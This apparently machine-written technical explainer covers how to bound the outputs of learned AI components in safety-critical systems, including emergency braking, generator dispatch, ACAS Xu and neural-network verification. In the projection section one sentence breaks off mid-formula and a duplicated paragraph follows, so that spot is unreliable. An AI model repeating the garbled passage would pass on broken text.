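# Bounding the outputs of an AI component in a larger system

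## What bounding means and what kind of predictability it gives

Automated emergency braking applies a car's brakes without waiting for the driver when a collision is close. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) uses it as a running example of a learned model inside a larger machine. A machine-learned perception stage turns sensor readings into a list of nearby cars and cyclists, with a position, a bounding box and a direction of motion for each. A decision module uses only this list to work out whether a crash is coming and, if so, overrides the driver. An error in the list can therefore make the car brake hard for a cyclist who does not exist, perhaps with a lorry close behind, or fail to brake for a real one.

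Bounding means limiting what a learned part like this can pass on to the rest of the system. An *AI component* is a learned model, such as a neural network or a language model, whose output is used by other parts of a larger system. A *downstream component* is any software, machine or person that acts on this output. Here, the downstream components are the decision module and, after it, the brakes. The *output space* is the set of all outputs the AI component could produce, including those nobody has seen yet. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it writes in) has 10^500 possible outputs of 100 tokens. A *bound* is an enforced limit that keeps outputs, or their effects, within a set fixed in advance.

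The definition includes the word "enforced" because a language model instructed to answer only yes or no can still give another answer. The restriction becomes a bound when a program discards every answer other than yes or no.

Learned models need bounding more than most software does because their behaviour on new inputs is hard to foresee. Rueß and Burton give several reasons: training data may not represent the real operating conditions, training is a random search that can produce a model that gets even its training examples wrong, and small changes to an input can change the output a great deal. A bound removes none of these problems. If the perception stage is only allowed to report objects within 150 metres of the car, it can still report a cyclist at 40 metres when no cyclist is there.

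### Three kinds of predictability

"Predictable" can mean three things here. An AI component is *repeatable* if the same input always gives the same output. It is *bounded* if every output it can give, on any input, lies in a known set. *System safety* means that the whole system, including the component, the brakes, the car and the road, stays in acceptable states.

For emergency braking, Rueß and Burton write system safety as EB(S) ⊆ S, where S is the set of known safe states. The formula means that the braking function EB takes any state in S to a state in S. If every step has this property, a car that starts in S never leaves it. S is hard to specify because nobody can fully describe the road. What counts as acceptable is also partly a social choice. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk by how often harm occurs and how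 severe it is, and counts a system as safe once that risk falls below the level society tolerates.

Repeatability, boundedness and safety can each hold without the other two. A perfectly repeatable language model that writes commands for a computer to run always gives the same command for the same request. But nobody can list the commands it might write for untried requests, and one of them may delete the wrong folder. If a network chooses a braking force partly at random and a limiter keeps the force between zero and the maximum, every output is in range. But identical scenes can give different forces, and full braking, though in range, is dangerous in fast traffic. A learned boiler controller that might output any burner setting, and a different one each time, is neither repeatable nor bounded. The boiler can still be safe because a bimetallic switch cuts the gas before the water gets too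 hot.

To show that a system is safe by bounding a component's outputs, one must also show that every permitted output is harmless in every state where the component might produce it. No fixed range of braking force can meet that condition, since full force can save a life in one situation and cause a crash in another. Useful bounds often have to depend on the state of the system as well as the output.

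### Why a language model can vary at temperature zero

People tend to take repeatability for granted in a computer program, and hosted language models often lack it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice. At temperature zero the program always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt ought to give the same text. In the experiment in Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025), the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" went to one open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero. Back came 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens. At token 103, 992 runs placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". (Both are true.)

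The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and the fastest way to split up the sums depends on how many requests the batch contains. Other users' traffic therefore changes the order of addition, which shifts the rounding slightly. Where two candidate tokens are nearly tied, this shift can change which one is chosen, and the texts diverge from there because each later token depends on the earlier ones. A common explanation is that the many cores of a graphics chip finish their work in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines reject it for this case, because the calculation that produces text normally contains no step where the finishing order matters, and the same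 batch of requests gives the same numbers every time.

The researchers then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds on the standard software, 55 on the first repeatable version and 42 on an improved one. Repeatability lets engineers reproduce a failure that they find in testing, but it doesn't reduce the set of possible outputs, and an error would now appear in all 1,000 answers.

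### What testing can and cannot support

Testing an AI component until everyone trusts it can be an alternative to bounding its outputs when the reliability requirements are moderate, but not when they are most critical, because demonstrating a low enough failure rate would take an impractical amount of testing.

The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement excludes software faults. It is less extreme than it looks, because at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a one in ten chance of such a failure over a 30-year life, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

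Suppose failures arrive at random at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing none in t hours is then e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 10^−9, a tester needs a failure-free run so long that a system failing at exactly that rate would survive it only 5% of the time:

e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/10^−9 = 3 billion hours.

That is about 340,000 years without a failure. Testing more copies at once shortens the wait, but not by enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed to fail with probability 10^−9 in a ten-hour mission, a limit ten times stricter. The expected wait for a single failure is 1,141,550 years with one unit on test, and still 114 years with 10,000 units. They add that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely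 afford more than ten.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument, which starts from an observer's prior belief and updates it on the evidence. For an observer with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run t₀ hours without failure will run another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run a thousand hours without failure therefore has an even chance of running another thousand. An observer who wants a median life of a billion hours must first see a billion hours without failure, or else have a very strong belief from some other source.

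Littlewood and Strigini find each of the other sources of evidence too weak. Fixing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent faults show up early and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A good record with a development method helps only a little. After ten successes in ten projects, the same style of reasoning gives the eleventh an 11/12 probability of success. Using several versions of a program written by separate teams improves reliability, but much less than if the versions failed independently, because an input that is hard for one version tends to be hard for the others.

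There are fair objections to applying this argument to every system. Butler and Finelli concede that a system which receives few inputs can escape the problem if testers can run it much faster than real time. In their example, with one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing takes 1.32 years instead of a million. Flight controls, by contrast, take ten or more inputs a second. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, and they deny ever having set one numerical limit for all systems. The doubt is then whether the simulator can be trusted, and whether the "oracle", the procedure that decides if each test answer was correct, can be trusted too.

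AI components are hard to test for two reasons. Test results carry over only to conditions like those tested, and new conditions keep arising on roads and in hospitals. The larger problem is the oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is correct. One line of code can check that a braking request is within a permitted range, but checking that it was the right request requires a judgement about the scene.

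Testing can still show that an AI component usually performs well. By the same formula, showing a rate of no more than one failure in 10,000 hours takes about 30,000 hours without a failure, or under two weeks with 100 units running at once. But an engineer needs some other reason to believe that the component's rare failures do no serious harm.

### Where the idea comes from

Rushby (1988) proposed such a ground in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report for NASA. AI at the time consisted mostly of expert systems, programs that apply hand-written rules, sometimes thousands of them. Rushby objected that these programs usually had no specification, so users could not recognise a failure. He suggested splitting the requirement for competence into *desired competency*, which describes how well the system should perform, and *minimum competency*, which describes how badly it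 may perform. The first is often vague, but the second can sometimes be exact.

Rushby's example was AALPS, a program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft. It was hard to define the best plan, and harder to check that a given plan was the best. But the aircraft had to stay balanced, even while heavy equipment moved through the hold and dropped out by parachute. A separate program could check any plan for this by computing the centre of gravity at each stage of unloading. The check covered only balance, so a plan that passed might still waste half the hold. Rushby thought that whether AI entered serious use at all might depend more on formal guarantees about "how badly it can perform" than on evidence of how well it usually performed.

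The approach depends on finding a minimum that a program can check, and Rushby expected this to be possible mainly where the task is to optimise something. Medical diagnosis is harder. A panel of experts judged 65% of the recommendations of MYCIN, a medical expert system, to be correct, and no human practitioner in the same blind comparison scored above 62.5%. Without an agreed right answer, a checking program has little to compute.

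Sha (2001) applied a related idea to running systems. His paper questioned the common belief that software diversity makes a system robust, and proposed "using simplicity to control complexity". Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, describes the design as switching between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. The complex, high-performance controller normally runs the system, and the simple, trusted one can take over. This helps because the safety claim then depends on the simple controller and the switch, which engineers may be able to verify fully.

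How much assurance proofs can offer is debatable. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that proofs might one day give practically complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but that they could not yet do so for any problem. A proof also applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description can be wrong. The same problem remains with a simple guard, but engineers have far less to describe.

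### Where a bound can sit

In the braking example a bound can sit at four places between the learned model and the wheels.

- **In the model.** If a network sets the braking force, its last step can squash any number into the range from zero to one, so that it cannot ask for more than full force.
- **At its output.** A separate check can reject an object list that is physically impossible, such as one in which a cyclist moves 30 metres in a tenth of a second.
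- **At the interface.** The two modules can agree on units, ranges and timing, and the decision module can refuse a list that arrives too late.
- **At the actuator.** The brake controller can cap how hard and how long the function may brake, whatever the software upstream requests.

A cap at the brakes, unlike a limit inside the network, also covers faults in the decision module and the wiring. But the brake controller receives only a number for the force, so it can't distinguish braking for a real cyclist from braking for a false detection.

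## Building numerical limits into a model

The final layer of a neural network usually computes weighted sums, which could be minus 40 or two million. Engineers can limit the output by adding a fixed arithmetic step that maps these sums, the network's *raw output*, to a value in a permitted set. Training never changes this step, so the limit holds for every input and any weights, including those from a training run that went wrong.

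For example, two electricity generators might have to supply exactly 100 MW together. The first can produce at most 70 MW and the second at most 60 MW, and neither can go below zero. A neural network that divides the load between them outputs 80 MW for the first and 40 MW for the second. This exceeds the first generator's cap and overshoots the required total by 20 MW.

### Clamping each number

*Hard clamping* sets any value above the upper limit to the upper limit, and any value below the lower limit to the lower limit. For a range from 0 to 1, the formula is max(min(b, 1), 0), where b is the raw value. *Expected Policy Gradients for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes this as the typical solution for machines with physical limits, such as a robot arm that has a maximum acceleration.

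*Smooth clamping* uses an S-shaped curve that flattens towards the limits. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so M·tanh(u) lies between −M and M for any raw value u. *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), a widely used method for training controllers by trial and error, bounds its actions with tanh. A scaled sigmoid can bound a range that starts at zero. The first generator's output could be 70/(1 + e^(−u)), which gives 35 MW for a raw value of 0, 66.7 MW for 3 and 69.5 MW for 5.

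Clamping takes almost no computation, but it treats each number separately. Hard clamping turns the proposal of 80 and 40 into 70 and 40, which brings both generators within their caps but leaves the total wrong, at 110 MW. Fixed limits also ignore how a machine is moving, so they can allow a steering angle that is dangerous at its current speed. In common numerical libraries, clamping also leaves the code for "not a number" unchanged, which a program produces when it divides zero by zero.

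### Choosing from a fixed menu

A network can instead score each entry on a fixed list, and the program takes the highest-scoring entry. For the generators, the list might contain the splits 40/60, 50/50, 60/40, and 70/30. Each split meets both caps and the total, so no choice can break a rule.

This menu is too coarse to include 63 and 37 MW, and none of its options work once demand rises to 110 MW. Finer menus quickly become very large. Ten generators with ten levels each have ten billion combinations.

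Softmax, the function that usually turns scores into probabilities, can also enforce a total directly. It produces positive shares that add up to one, so multiplying them by 100 MW always gives outputs that total 100 MW. But it doesn't enforce a separate cap on each generator, so shares of 0.8 and 0.2 give 80 and 20 MW, which puts the first generator over its cap again.

### Projecting onto several constraints at once

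*Projection* replaces the raw output with the nearest point that satisfies every constraint. For the generators, this means choosing outputs g₁ and g₂ that minimise

A model can include a final layer that replaces its raw output with the nearest values that satisfy the numerical limits. For example, if the raw output is (80, 40), the layer finds the values of g₁ and g₂ that minimize (g₁ − 80)² + (g₂ − 40)², subject to g₁ + g₂ = 100, 0 ≤ g₁ ≤ 70 and 0 ≤ g₂ ≤ 60. The result is (70, 30).

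Substituting g₂ = 100 − g₁ gives (g₁ − 80)² + (60 − g₁)², which is smallest at g₁ = 70. The projected output is g₁ = 70 and g₂ = 30, which meets both caps and the total.

With two generators, finding the nearest point that meets the constraints takes one line of algebra, but with hundreds of constraints a program has to search for it. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) splits the constraints into two groups that are each easy to project onto, then repeats a short calculation that uses both groups until the results settle. If the program stops early, the equalities (such as the total) still hold exactly, but the output may slightly violate the inequalities (such as the caps).

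The search works reliably when the permitted set is convex, meaning that every point on a straight line between two permitted points is also permitted. A generator that must either be off or run at 20 MW or more breaks this condition. A proposal of 10 MW is equally close to 0 and 20 MW, so projection does not determine which to choose. If demand rises to 140 MW, no point is permitted because the caps add up to 130 MW. The system then needs a fallback.

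The nearest allowed output also isn't always the best one. If the second generator burns cheaper fuel, 40 and 60 would cost less than 70 and 30. The projection formula doesn't include fuel prices, so the result can account for cost only through the network's proposal.

### Training with the limit in place

Networks learn by gradient descent. The training program calculates how a small change to each weight would change the error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. This calculation runs backwards from the final output, so it has to pass through the limiting step.

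A hard clamp can completely prevent a network from learning from an error. Suppose the network proposes 80 MW for a generator when the right answer is 50, and the clamp limits the output to 70, leaving an error of 20. Lowering the raw value from 80 to 79 would still give an output of 70, so the gradient is zero and this error doesn't change the weights. *NFPO* (2026), a paper on robot learning, calls samples beyond a hard limit "gradient-dead".

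Smooth clamping with tanh weakens the training signal instead of cutting it off. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(u), which is 1 at the centre, about 0.01 at a raw value of 3 and about 0.001 at 4. *Beyond Distributions* (2025) found that 46.4% of the raw samples in a controller trained with Soft Actor-Critic fell in regions where the slope was below 0.05. Flat regions also hinder trial-and-error learning, which often relies on random noise to discover better actions. *Striving for Simplicity and Performance in Off-Policy DRL* (2019) points out that if the network's value is already far along the flat part of the curve, the noise hardly changes the action and exploration stops. One remedy, used in *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026), is to clip the raw value before it enters tanh.

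Projection also loses part of the training signal. The proposals 80 and 40, 90 and 50, and 100 and 40 all project to 70 and 30, so they all give the same training loss. Schneider and Kuhn (2026) call this gradient saturation in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*. Their alternative moves the raw output along a straight line toward a fixed point well inside the permitted set, so that the result is always inside the boundary. Different raw outputs then always give different permitted outputs. But the best answer is often exactly on the boundary, as when the cheapest generator runs at full power, and this method can only approach it.

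The harm from saturation seems to depend on the task. Schneider and Kuhn trained networks to distribute taxis over 150 zones of New York, with a cap on each zone. Networks using ordinary projection met 72% of demand, while those using each of four other ways of enforcing the same limits met 84%. In their power-grid test, described below, ordinary projection gave the cheapest schedules.

Engineers could avoid these problems by training a network without limits and adding the projection afterwards. Aebersold, Massoudi and Fuge (2026) tested this in *Only Project Once* on six artificial problems where the best possible score was zero. The added projection made nearly every output permissible, but the average score was 3.32, against 0.01 for a network trained to account for the same kind of projection. One of the six problems accounts for nearly all of the difference. If a network is trained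 without regard to the projection, its outputs can be poor once projected.

### DC3 and HardNet

*DC3* (Donti, Rolnick and Kolter, 2021) treats equalities and inequalities separately. The network outputs only some of the numbers, and the program computes the rest from the equalities. Suppose two generators must produce 100 MW in total, and the first is capped at 70 MW. The network might output 80 MW for the first, and the program would then compute 20 MW for the second. The total is right, but the first generator is 10 MW over its cap.

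A correction stage then reduces the excess in small steps while keeping the total fixed. Each step follows the gradient of the squared excess, which is 2 × 10 = 20 at the start. With a step size of 0.1, the outputs move by 2 MW to 78 and 22, and then to 76.4 and 23.6. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining excess, so after ten steps the first generator is still about 1.1 MW over its limit. A step size of 0.5 would have removed the whole excess in one step, but the right size differs from problem to problem.

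For this reason, DC3 also penalises leftover violations during training so the network's proposals start close to the permitted set. In a test with 100 variables, removing the penalty raised the average largest inequality violation from 0.00 to 23.83. Donti and colleagues also tried the method on a 57-node power network with non-convex equations. It ran about ten times faster than a conventional solver, and its average cost on 97 of the 100 test cases was within 0.22% of the solver's. On the other three, DC3's costs were up to 5.51% below the optimum because its outputs slightly broke the constraints.

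Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, replace the gradual correction with a single formula. It covers limits of the form b_low ≤ Ay ≤ b_high, where y is the raw output and each row of the matrix A describes one constraint. The corrected output is

y + A⁺[max(b_low − Ay, 0) − max(Ay − b_high, 0)].

The two maxima measure how far the proposed outputs fall below or above each constraint's limits. A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts those amounts into changes to the outputs. The formula works only if a permitted point exists and A has no more rows than there are outputs. The generator example has two outputs and three rows (one total and two caps), so an engineer must first use the total to eliminate the second generator's output. That leaves one output with the limits 40 ≤ g₁ ≤ 70, where the 40 comes from the second generator's cap. A proposal of 80 becomes 80 + 0 − 10 = 70, and the second generator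 supplies the other 30.

When there are several constraints, the result is generally not the nearest permitted point. The formula adjusts the output so that each broken constraint is met exactly at its limit and the values of the satisfied ones stay the same. Min and Azizan prove that a large enough network with this step can still approximate any continuous function that obeys the limits, though training may not find the weights to do so.

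Limits can improve accuracy where data is missing. In one of Min and Azizan's tests, networks learned a curve from 50 points between −1.2 and 1.2, with known forbidden regions across the range from −2 to 2. Over the whole range, the plain network had a mean squared error of 1.85, DC3 had 1.15 and HardNet had 0.16. DC3's outputs entered the forbidden regions by up to 2.31, while HardNet's never did.

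A harder test used 100 variables, 50 equalities and 50 inequalities. Lower scores are better, but a score below the solver's is a sign of violated constraints.

| Method | Score | Largest inequality violation | Largest equality violation | Time on the test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −14.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,182 ms |
| Plain network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.32 ms |
| Network with penalties only | −13.13 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.37 ms |
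| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.61 ms |
| HardNet | −14.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.69 ms |

The plain network's excellent score doesn't count, because it broke all 50 equality constraints. HardNet came within about 1.3% of the solver's score, and DC3 within about 12%. These results call for some caution because Min and Azizan were comparing their own method, HardNet, with a rival. HardNet's formula covers only linear constraints. *HardNet++* (2026) extends the method to nonlinear constraints, using repeated steps to satisfy them within any chosen tolerance, if they are regular enough.

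### What projection costs in computing time

Schneider and Kuhn's grid experiment resembles the generator example but is larger. A network took changing fuel costs as input and set the generators on a standard test grid with 118 nodes. The outputs had to match demand, stay within each generator's range and keep every power line below its limit. Ordinary projection took 2,821 ms to produce its outputs and more than two hours to train. Schneider and Kuhn's layer took 0.85 ms and trained in under four seconds. RAYEN, an older layer that moves outputs along a line but stops exactly at the boundary, took 0.68 ms.

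The two fast layers were somewhat less accurate than projection. Their relative cost gap, which is zero for a perfect schedule, was 0.03, against 0.01 for projection. All three methods are built to keep every output permissible, and the two fast layers did so in every test case on a smaller grid of 14 nodes with varying demand. But on a task of routing goods through a network of eight nodes, their gap was about 1.5, against 0.10 for projection. Projection was clearly the better choice for that task, unless the answer was needed within milliseconds.

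Solver-based projection is slow because it runs a general-purpose solver for every output. Formulas tailored to the problem can avoid this. For small power sources on a local grid, *Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (2026) reports a direct formula that runs 28 times faster than solver-based projection and loses 0.059% in cost.

Training can take the larger share of computation, because many methods run all the correction steps for each training example and then calculate backwards through every one. Aebersold and colleagues run a single step without calculating backwards through it, and use the violation that remains to set the penalty for each constraint. On a version of DC3's 57-node power problem with more constraints, their method trained in 3 hours 50 minutes, compared with 9 hours 52 minutes for DC3. The solutions had similar costs,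 and the largest violation fell from 0.0053 to 0.0015. Neither violation is zero, so an engineer who needs a strict cap would have to set the limit slightly inside the real one or clamp the output again afterwards.

Sometimes a network isn't worth using. On a simpler problem with linear constraints, Donti and colleagues found that a specialised solver reached the exact optimum about nine times faster than DC3, assuming one processor for each of the 833 test cases. DC3's answers were on average 10.59% worse.

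### What a limited output hides

A limited output looks normal even when the network's original proposal was absurd. If a faulty sensor led the network to propose 800 and 400 MW, projection would deliver 70 and 30, just as it did for 80 and 40. Operators would see a sensible schedule and have no reason to suspect the sensor. Smooth clamping has the same problem. *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021) describes this as "windup", in which the raw value fed into tanh can grow without bound and have no further effect on the output.

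To keep the information that the limit removes, the program can log the raw output next to the final one and attach a flag for downstream components when the two are far apart. The distance between them is a natural measure of how much the limit changed the output. It is about 14 MW for the proposal of 80 and 40 MW, and about 818 MW for 800 and 400 MW.

The threshold for the flag has to come from records of normal operation. If nearly half of a healthy controller's raw values lie on the flat part of the curve, as in the Soft Actor-Critic example, people would soon ignore a flag on every one of them. During training, Aebersold and colleagues penalise how far the correction moves each output, which keeps corrections small in ordinary use. They do this to get better solutions, but it should also make a large correction stand out.

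A flag can't catch a wrong proposal that falls within the limits, or an error in the limits. Aebersold and colleagues note that every method of this kind satisfies the constraints only as the program calculates them. If a fault has cut the first generator's real capacity to 50 MW and nobody has updated the cap, a proposal of 65 and 35 MW passes through unchanged, and the log shows a correction of zero.

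## Proving in advance what a trained network can output

An engineer can prove that a trained network's output stays within the limits for every input in some range, without changing the network or using clamping or projection to change its output. The proof is done before deployment, so it adds no computing time while the system runs. A failed attempt often turns up an input whose output breaks the limits, so the engineer can see where the network goes wrong.

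*Output-range verification* proves limits on what a trained network can output. The engineer chooses a lower and an upper limit for each input number, which together define a box of inputs. A program called a verifier then computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from that box. If every output in the set is permitted, the proof succeeds. The set can safely be larger than the true range, because the extra outputs can make a proof fail but can't make a false one succeed. A verifier is *sound* if everything it reports as proven is true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it always determines whether all the network's possible outputs are permitted.

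### Interval arithmetic on a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It has two hidden nodes that use ReLU, a common function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The output is

ReLU(x − y) + ReLU(y − x).

Interval arithmetic carries the limits through the network one step at a time.

1. The smallest possible value of x − y is 0 − 1 = −1 and the largest is 1 − 0 = 1, so its interval is [−1, 1]. The same goes for y − x.
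2. ReLU turns [−1, 1] into [0, 1] at each node.
3. Adding the two intervals gives [0, 2].

The true range is [0, 1], because the network computes the distance between x and y. An output of 2 would need x = 1 and y = 0 for the first node but x = 0 and y = 1 for the second. Interval arithmetic allows this impossible combination because it keeps a separate range for each node and ignores that both nodes use the same x and y.

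The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. But in a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the final interval can be too wide to prove anything useful.

### Removing the slack

One improvement is to keep formulas in place of bare numbers. Write a for x − y and b for y − x. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(a) never rises above the straight line (a + 1)/2, which joins its values at the two ends. The same line works for b, so the output is at most

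(a + 1)/2 + (b + 1)/2 = (a + b)/2 + 1.

Since a + b is always zero, the output is at most 1, which removes the slack from the bound. This technique, *linear relaxation*, replaces each bend in the network with straight lines above and below it. It usually leaves some slack, as it does at x = y = 0.5, where the network's output is 0 but the lines only guarantee that it is at most 1.

Another improvement is to cut the input box into pieces and bound the output on each one separately. The engineer could cut the square of inputs into four quarters and use plain intervals again. Where x and y are both at most 0.5, both differences lie in [−0.5, 0.5], so each node adds at most 0.5 and the total is at most 1. Where x is at least 0.5 and y is at most 0.5, y − x is never positive, so the second node adds nothing and the total is again at most 1. The other two quarters work the same way, so these four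 quick calculations together give the exact range.

The computation required depends on the number of inputs. Halving the range of every input divides the input space of a five-input network into 32 pieces. For a small colour image made of 3,072 numbers, the number of pieces has 925 digits.

Exact solvers can split on the ReLU nodes instead. Each node either passes its value through or outputs zero. Once the solver has fixed each node's state, the network is a linear formula, and standard methods can find its largest and smallest values. In the small example, the output is x − y when x is larger and y − x when y is larger, and neither can exceed 1. Two nodes have four combinations of states, but 300 nodes have about 2 × 10^90. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) shows that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially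 long in the worst case.

The leading verifiers combine these ideas in a procedure called *branch and bound*. They first apply a relaxation to the whole problem. If the result is too loose, they split the problem in two on one input or one node and try again on each half. They discard any half where the proof succeeds and continue splitting only the parts that remain unproved.

### ACAS Xu and the first proofs

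ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It gives one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn to the left or right (1.5 degrees a second), or a strong turn to the left or right (3 degrees a second). Its designers first built it as a large lookup table that holds a score for each advisory in each situation. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. A situation consists of the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, both speeds, the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory.

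The table is too large to fit comfortably on certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce its scores. They used 45 networks, one for each combination of a previous advisory and a fixed value of the time until separation is lost. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and six hidden layers with 300 ReLU nodes in total.

Sources differ on how much memory this saves. Katz and colleagues say that the table needs over 2 GB and the networks less than 3 MB. Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, give 4 GB for the table and 150 MB for the networks, while slides by Pagetti (2023) give 4 GB and 3 MB. The lower figure for the networks fits their layout. With 50 nodes in each hidden layer, a network has 13,305 weights and offsets, so the 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB at four bytes per number.

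Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient for the networks, which accept any value between the table's entries and could give a bad advisory for an input that was never simulated.

The solver Reluplex searches for a counterexample, an input in the box whose output breaks the property. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear equations and limits. Each ReLU node has two variables, one for its value before the ReLU and one for its value after. Reluplex starts with values that may break some limits or the ReLU rule, then repairs these violations one at a time. After repairing the same node five times, it splits the problem into the node's two possible states. During the search, it also tightens the range of each variable by interval arithmetic. In many cases, after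 splitting on about a tenth of the nodes, the ranges determined the states of all the others. If every branch ends in a contradiction, no counterexample exists and the property holds.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions, with four hours for each. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. The best of the others answered three. The team then tried ten realistic properties, including these:

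| Property | Result | Total solver time |
|---|---|---|
| If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the 41 proofs |
| In one set of encounters with the intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | Proved for all 42 networks tested | 7.8 hours |
| If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
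| If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | Timed out on the one network tested | – |
| If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was "weak left", the advisory is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample found for the one network tested | 11.1 hours |

Another property required that "clear of conflict" never have the worst score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of the 36 networks for which it reached an answer. Katz and colleagues later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away.

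### Checking the network against the whole table

Damour and colleagues object that the ten properties have no explicit link to the collision-avoidance standard, so proving them all would not be enough to certify the system. They use the table as the specification because it is part of that standard. Their hybrid design uses the network wherever they can prove it agrees with the table, and a small part of the table everywhere else.

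They first divide the space of inputs into boxes, using the values at which the table has entries as the edges. For each box l, they collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners and check that

decisions_NN(l) ⊆ decisions_LUT(l).

The left side is the set of advisories that the network can give anywhere in the box, and the right side is the set collected from the table. If the table has "weak left" and "strong left" at the corners, the network may give either one at any point in the box. If it can give "clear of conflict" at any point, the box fails. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives only one advisory, so the network must give that advisory everywhere in the box.

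The aircraft's computer stores a list of the failed boxes along with their original table entries. Before each advisory, it finds the box that contains the current situation. If that box is on the list, the computer takes the advisory from the trusted table entries. Otherwise it uses the network.

Damour and colleagues tested this design on 304,000 boxes. They first ran DeepPoly, a fast verifier based on linear relaxation, for 14 to 16 minutes depending on the network. Two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, then took another 48 to 63 hours on the boxes DeepPoly could not settle. DeepPoly did well where the scores of different advisories were far apart. The exact solvers were needed mostly where the system orders a turn, and proofs for those cases are among the most important for safety.

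The amount of storage for failed boxes depended heavily on training. The networks from the Reluplex study needed 974 kB, while two new designs needed 4.1 kB and 4.0 kB. At 24 bytes per box, that is about 40,600 failed boxes for the old networks and about 170 for each new design. One of the new designs has the same layout as the old networks, with six hidden layers of 50 nodes, so its advantage presumably comes from how the researchers trained it. They trained and evaluated it on the entire table, which is normally bad practice because it rewards memorising, but here the aim was to reproduce the table as closely as possible.

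The experiment covers only the real system's horizontal avoidance, and it fixes the aircraft's speed at 438 feet per second and the intruder's at 414. Damour and colleagues argue that these speeds are the worst case most of the time, and that slower aircraft lead to similar advisories. This is a reasonable engineering argument, but it isn't a proof for other speeds. If both speeds vary, the number of boxes rises to about 36.8 million, 121 times as many. At the same rate per box, exact solving would take about 240 days instead of 48 hours. Many computers could share the work, though boxes that also span a range of speeds may be harder to verify.

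Within the region it covers, the hybrid system can only give an advisory that the table gives at some corner of the current box. This is much stronger than proving that the output is one of the five advisories, which was never in doubt. But if the table has the wrong advisory at a corner, the proof doesn't rule out the network giving it too.

### What current verifiers can handle

Verification has become much faster since 2017. Developers compare their tools in VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool can settle an instance by proving the property or finding a counterexample.

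*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 instances (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. It combines linear relaxation with branch and bound and runs on graphics chips. It also won in 2025, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025).

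The ten ACAS Xu properties make up 186 of the instances, each with a time limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. The 186 instances include the question about strong turns on which Reluplex had timed out. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples and then tries linear relaxation without splitting, settled 92, so simple methods are enough for about half of the instances.

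Results on other networks vary more. These are the winner's:

| Networks | Parameters | Input numbers | Instances settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Power-grid scheduling | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
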